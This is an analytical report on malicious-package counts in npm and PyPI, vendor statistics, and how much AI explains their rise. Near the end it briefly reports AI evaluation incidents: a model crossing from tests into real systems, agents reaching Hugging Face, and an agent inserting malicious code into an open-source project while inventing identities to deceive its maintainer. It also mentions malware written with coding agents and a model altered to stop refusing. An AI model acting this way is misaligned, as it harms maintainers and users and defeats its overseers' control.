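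Security tools are especially likely to trigger false alarms because their code can resemble malware. npm now asks their publishers to declare this and explain what the tool is for. The declaration gives reviewers useful context, but an attacker can write a plausible explanation or skip the declaration. Publishers can appeal if npm blocks their package, though GitHub hasn't said how long an appeal takes. A long wait could delay an urgent security fix.

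## How much malicious software there is and how much AI explains

A registry's scanning workload depends on how much malicious software people publish, and estimates for npm differ by a factor of about 40. Sonatype logged 454,648 new malicious packages in 2025, over 99% of them on npm. ReversingLabs, another security company, detected 10,819 on npm that year. Much of the gap probably exists because the companies define "malicious" differently.

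### What Sonatype counted

Sonatype's *Open Source Malware at the Gate* breaks down the 2025 packages by type. Each number in the last column is the total multiplied by Sonatype's percentage for that type.

| Type | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Repository abuse | 55.9% | 254,000 |
| Potentially unwanted applications | 27.5% | 125,000 |
| Sends out information about the computer | 5.7% | 26,000 |
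| Steals passwords, tokens or other secrets | 3.9% | 18,000 |
| Fetches other malware | 2.7% | 12,000 |
| Opens a back door | 2.1% | 9,500 |
| Hides what its code does | 1.6% | 7,300 |
| Corrupts data | 0.62% | 2,800 |

"Repository abuse" includes spam links and packages published to collect cryptocurrency rewards. "Potentially unwanted applications" include empty packages and demonstrations with a password left in the code. Sonatype says these applications don't necessarily compromise the developer who installs them. These two types make up 83% of the total. One package can fit several types, yet the shares add up to 100%, so they may be shares of labels rather than packages.

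One campaign, IndonesianFoods, accounted for 169,538 packages, or 37% of the year's total. Many of its packages exploited tea.xyz, a scheme that rewards open-source developers. Scripts published near-empty packages that depended on one another, which made them look widely used. AWS's *Amazon Inspector detects over 150,000 malicious packages linked to token farming campaign* says the packages contained no overtly malicious code. Kaspersky's *Spam packages in npm* calls them junk and counts 89,000 of them.

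Bulk abuse of npm distorts any trend in the number of malicious packages. Sonatype's *Open Source Malware Index Q4 2025* reports 394,877 new malicious packages in the last quarter of 2025, about 87% of the year's total. Sonatype (2026) found only 21,764 in the next quarter, a fall of 94%. Sonatype's *Q2 2026 Open Source Malware Index* then put the all-time total above 1.8 million, roughly 450,000 more than three months earlier, and most of the activity was again bulk abuse of npm.

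Sonatype's running totals of malicious packages don't add up. It gave 1,233,219 for the end of 2025. Adding the 21,764 from the first quarter of 2026 makes 1,254,983, but the company reported 1,346,867. The difference of about 92,000 may be because Sonatype changed the starting year of its count from 2019 to 2017 between the two totals.

The number of packages that steal secrets is a better guide to danger, and it has varied much less than the headline figure. If 3.9% of the malicious packages in 2025 stole secrets, they averaged about 4,400 a quarter. Sonatype counted about 4,200 in the first quarter of 2026. The second quarter was worse, with 4,117 on PyPI and NuGet (Microsoft's registry) before counting npm, which is a cause for concern.

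### The same flood in the public databases

Researchers who distrust vendors' figures often use the OSV database, which includes a list of malicious packages from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). *A Time Series Analysis of Malware Uploads to Programming Language Ecosystems* (Ruohonen and Saddiqa, 2025) reports 30,269 malware records for six registries up to March 2025, including 20,481 for npm and 8,966 for PyPI. From 2022 onwards, the median was 37 new records a week.

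In November 2025, AWS submitted more than 150,000 packages from the reward-farming campaign to OpenSSF, five times as many records as Ruohonen and Saddiqa had found in total. Each package received an identifier marking it as malicious. OSV's record for one of them, *MAL-2025-99056* (2025), has the summary "Malicious code", but its description attributes the package to the reward campaign. Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *Malware in Open Source Ecosystems Becomes Largest Threat to Supply Chains* cites Endor Labs' finding that more than 90% of OSV's malware advisories date from 2025. Most of those advisories probably come from this one campaign, so OSV's count isn't independent evidence that dangerous packages multiplied.

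Counts shrink further when researchers group related packages. The 1,654 hijacked npm packages in Santos-Grueiro's census, for example, came from 33 incidents. *Open Source, Open Threats?* (2025) found 4,456 reports of deliberately embedded malicious code from 2017 to 2025, 99% of them in npm and PyPI. *Autonomous OSS Threat Detection via Taxonomy-Aligned LLMs* (2026) collected 999 incidents from 2018 to 2026 and checked each against its source by hand, but doesn't describe the collection as complete.

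Sonatype's figures for the second Shai-Hulud worm vary greatly with the choice of unit. *Open Source Malware at the Gate* lists 49 packages, while the quarterly index links more than 2,100 to the same campaign. Neither document explains the difference.

### From 2–4% to 47.3%

A second Sonatype figure is more relevant to clones. *Attacking the Assembly Line* reports that targeted attacks, which it describes as mostly imitating trusted software, made up 2% to 4% of classified malware advisories each year from 2021 to 2024 and 47.3% in 2025. An advisory covers one package or a group of related ones, so the flood of reward-farming packages can't have dominated the count. The number of targeted advisories rose from 28 in 2023 to 1,576 in 2025.

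Some of the figures don't match. The web page gives 3,430 advisories for 2025, while the PDF edition of *Attacking the Assembly Line* gives 4,001. Both give 1,576 targeted advisories, which is 46% of the first total and 39% of the second, though Sonatype may have left unclassified advisories out of its percentage. The PDF also reports a 75-fold increase in two years, but going from 28 to 1,576 is a 56-fold increase.

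A bigger problem is that the share barely moved for four years, then jumped more than tenfold in one. Attackers may have changed tactics that quickly, but a new way of classifying advisories would produce the same pattern. Sonatype acknowledges that improvements in its research and "ongoing refinements" to its classification may have influenced the results, but it doesn't say whether it applied the 2025 rules to older advisories.

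Reclassification could explain the whole jump only if analysts had previously missed most targeted advisories. Sonatype averaged 931 advisories a year from 2021 to 2023. If 47.3% of those had been targeted, there would have been about 440 a year, and analysts would have recognised only 28 of them in 2023. Missing 94% seems like a lot for an established category, but not for one that analysts had hardly begun to use. Some of the increase is probably real, since impersonation also appears in many of the cases from GitHub and the app stores, but comparing 47.3% with 2–4% is not a reliable way to measure how much.

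In its report's subtitle, Sonatype credits AI with turning mass spam into precision operations, but in the body it writes of the growth in sophisticated techniques, "That does not prove AI caused the shift". The timing also gives little support to the AI explanation, because Sonatype dates its "AI era" from 2024, when the targeted share was still between 2% and 4%.

### Published, downloaded and harmed

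A count of packages gives a junk package that nobody installs the same weight as a hijacked package with millions of users. LiteLLM, compromised in March, counts as one package, but its malicious versions had over 119,000 downloads in the two hours and 32 minutes before quarantine, according to PyPI (2026).

Download counts are a poor measure of how many victims there are, because automated systems make many of the downloads. Axios has more than 100 million downloads a week, an average of about 1.8 million every three hours. According to Kaspersky, cited in *Fake ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini apps now used as bait for malware attacks* (Shivam, 2026), its malicious versions were available for about three hours and reached hundreds of devices. Kaspersky presumably sees only some of the affected devices, so the true number is likely higher, but the average number of downloads in three hours is thousands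 of times the number of devices it reported.

Sonatype also counts how often its firewall blocks a customer's attempt to download malware. These blocked attempts rose 13%, from 120,612 in the last quarter of 2025 to 136,107 in the first quarter of 2026, while the number of new malicious packages fell 94%. Blocked attempts reflect what users face more closely than the number of new packages does, but they also rise when Sonatype gains customers or when one build script keeps requesting the same malicious package.

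Measured by downloads, a few groups of attackers matter far more than the rest. OpenSourceMalware's *The Software Supply Chain Malware Landscape* found that hijacked packages made up less than 10% of weekly reports for most of the first quarter of 2026, before a worm called Mini Shai-Hulud spread. From late April, one group, TeamPCP, accounted for 84% of the malicious packages with over a million weekly downloads.

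None of these figures measures how many people were harmed. The closest is a Kaspersky survey, also in Shivam's article, in which 31% of large businesses said a supply-chain attack had affected them. "Affected" could mean anything from having a database stolen to spending a few hours changing passwords.

### More copies

AI could add to the problem by producing more malicious copies, disguising them better, filling registries with legitimate new software that makes them harder to spot, or giving criminals popular new brands to imitate.

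Of these explanations for the 2025 total, mass production is the weakest. The reward farmers used scripts that generated random names and published a new package every seven seconds, which a loop and a word list can do. OpenSourceMalware says the people behind IndonesianFoods had been preparing it for more than two years. Sonatype attributes the quarter's volume to "scripted and AI-assisted tooling" without separating the two. The best-documented use of AI in this episode was by AWS, which found the packages by pairing a new detection rule with AI.

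More dangerous groups also reuse code. In 2025, Sonatype identified over 800 packages from Lazarus, a North Korean group, and traced 341 of them to 32 originals. Either an AI model or a template could produce such variants.

### Malware written with models

Attackers have used AI models to write malware. Sophos, a security company that monitors its customers' systems, found the clearest case. Its *Fake AI, real malware* traces a custom remote-control program to a public repository whose commit history shows a person building it over several days with Claude as the coding agent. The program worked, but Sophos' ordinary behavioural detection flagged it as soon as it reached a monitored computer.

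In a second case, an attacker used the coding tool Cursor to develop and test ways of evading detection. Sophos calls the evidence of AI use in a third case, a ransomware attack, circumstantial. Some of the commands had the tidy explanatory comments that AI models tend to write, and the ransomware was so crude that it encrypted its own ransom note. A person directed the work in all three cases, and none involved a cloned package or application.

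AI developers' disclosures are better evidence of what models can do than of what criminals do with them. Sophos cites Anthropic's review of 141,006 evaluation runs, in which a model crossed from a test into real systems three times, and the OpenAI test agents that reached Hugging Face. Shivam describes a more relevant incident, which the UK's AI Security Institute reported. During a cybersecurity evaluation, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented online identities to persuade the maintainer to accept it. Jia Tan's plan was much the same but took two years of work.

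Attackers' use of AI therefore seems to lag behind what the models can do, and Sophos agrees. It warns that the intrusions it reviewed are already several months old, which is a long time in this field. So a low count of AI-written malware up to mid-2026 is poor evidence of how much there will be in 2027.

It may also be an undercount. Sophos could trace the remote-control program to AI because its author left the source code and an AI credit public. Most malware comes without a commit history, and detectors for AI-written code are unreliable even on legitimate programs.

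### Better disguise

Sonatype found that the share of advisories involving hidden code, back doors or malware that arrives in stages rose from 15.5% in 2021–2023 to 25.5% since 2024. AI models make these techniques easier, but tools that scramble code automatically existed long before coding models. Sonatype also found that, outside the large abuse campaigns, the number of distinct malicious payloads grew by more than 50%, far less than the number of advisories, which nearly quadrupled.

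These indicators also describe how malware hides from analysts, but an impostor has to fool users. These datasets don't measure whether fake readmes and websites have improved, or whether people now install a larger share of the fakes they come across. AI may help impostors most with disguise, but the evidence for this consists of individual cases.

### More new software to hide among

Honest programmers have become much more productive, which shows in the number of new projects on PyPI. PyPI (2025) counted more than 130,000 that year, or about 360 a day. By April 2026, it was receiving 700 to 800 a day. PyPI doesn't say how many were written with AI, but the near-doubling is consistent with the surge in App Store submissions that Apple attributes to AI tools.

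As the number of new packages grows, reviewers have less time for each one, and an unfamiliar package stands out less. The headline counts of malicious packages don't measure this effect, and they even fall if fakes escape notice.

Removal times would be better evidence. PyPI processed over 2,000 malware reports in 2025, 66% of them within four hours and 92% within a day. If the number of packages is making malware harder to spot, the time from upload to first report should grow. These figures can't show whether it has, because they cover only one year and measure time from when a report is filed.

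### AI brands as bait

Between July 2025 and June 2026, Sophos tagged 86 cases for AI involvement. Its analysts reviewed them and found that 25 were harmless AI developer tools that had triggered an alert, and 27 merely contained an AI-related word. They confirmed AI involvement in the remaining 34, nearly all of which involved fake versions of AI sites and software.

The analysts then added four cases from their own investigations, for a total of 38. Attackers impersonated AI software in 30 of these, and 26 cases used the Claude brand. Attackers used AI as a tool in only three cases (the remote-control program, the Cursor case and the possible ransomware case), all among the four that the analysts added. The tagging apparently picked up AI brand names well but missed AI-written malware entirely, so the ratio of 35 to three exaggerates how rare such malware is.

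In August, Kaspersky published a count of 92,000 attacks disguised as AI services in 2026. Fake ChatGPT applications made up 49%, and fake Claude and Gemini applications 18% each. Kaspersky also found more than 15,000 malware samples posing as agentic AI software. A criminal can put ChatGPT's name on an old trojan in a few minutes without using a model. The count of attacks therefore shows that people want these products enough to download them from strangers, but not how criminals made the fakes.

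Using AI products as bait may not increase the total amount of malicious software. Criminals imitate whatever is popular, and someone who now offers a fake Claude might otherwise have offered a fake video editor. But AI brands do give criminals an advantage because the products are new, and many users don't yet know the official website or what a normal installation looks like.

### Explanations that don't need AI

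Stolen credentials explain many of the most harmful attacks. Google Cloud reports that from February to May 2026, TeamPCP used compromised packages to spread programs that steal credentials. With stolen credentials, a worm can reach hundreds of packages without anyone writing new code, as ChainDrop showed. According to CERT-EU, the EU institutions' cybersecurity service, TeamPCP then published the source code of Mini Shai-Hulud, and others soon adopted it. Those copycats got a working worm free, without needing a model to write one.

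Better detection raises the counts even when attackers' behaviour doesn't change. The surge in AWS's records, for example, began with a new detection rule. Ruohonen and Saddiqa suggest that publicity has a similar effect by prompting more companies to look, and articles about malware are associated with the number of reports in their model. But that association is partly a result of their method, because they counted the articles that the malware records cite.

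The companies that publish these totals also sell protection. Sonatype's quarterly reports promote its firewall, and CIO Influence's *The Hidden Costs of AI at Scale* reprints an announcement from JFrog, a competitor, that leads with 177,000 new malicious packages. Large totals attract attention, so these companies gain nothing by excluding junk packages. In October 2025, Sonatype's *Open Source Malware Surges 140% in Q3* announced that "the era of noisy, opportunistic malware is over" and that attackers were increasingly using AI. The noisiest campaign on record followed within weeks. This doesn't make the data false, and companies with a commercial interest don't always inflate their counts. Sophos also sells protection, and it excluded 52 of its 86 cases.

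The evidence suggests that AI explains little of the rise in the headline count, which is due mainly to reward farming. It is unclear how much AI has added to the smaller number of attacks that hurt people. The effect could be considerable without showing up in these figures.

### Data that could settle it

The explanations make different predictions, so better data could separate them.

| Explanation | What the data should show |
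|---|---|
| Reward farming | Counts fall when the rewards stop, while the number of packages that steal secrets hardly changes |
| New classification | Analysts who apply one set of rules to 2023 and 2025 find similar shares of targeted attacks |
| Better detection | Today's scanners find a lot of missed malware in old packages |
| Stolen credentials and worms | Harmful releases cluster in a few incidents, each following an earlier theft |
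| AI-made copies | More unconnected publishers release imitations with little code in common |
| AI-made disguises | A larger share of the people who see a fake install it |

Sonatype could test the classification explanation by asking analysts to classify a mix of old and new advisories with the dates removed. Testing the detection explanation requires old packages. Registries delete malware once someone reports it, but copies often survive on mirrors. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026) recovered 4,547 malicious versions from mirrors, so researchers could run one unchanged scanner over several years of uploads.

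Registries could fill in the last two rows from their own records, which show how many accounts publish lookalikes, how long each lookalike stays up and roughly how many separate computers download it. Publishing those figures for confirmed impostors, excluding downloads by mirrors and scanners, would be more useful than publishing another total.

AI developers could compare the code in confirmed malicious packages with what their models have written, where they still have those records. Nobody else can do this. A match would be strong evidence that a model wrote the code. Finding no match would be weaker evidence that none did, because criminals can run open-weight models on their own computers. Sophos cites leaked chats in which a ransomware group recommended that its members use an open-weight model altered so that it no longer refused requests.
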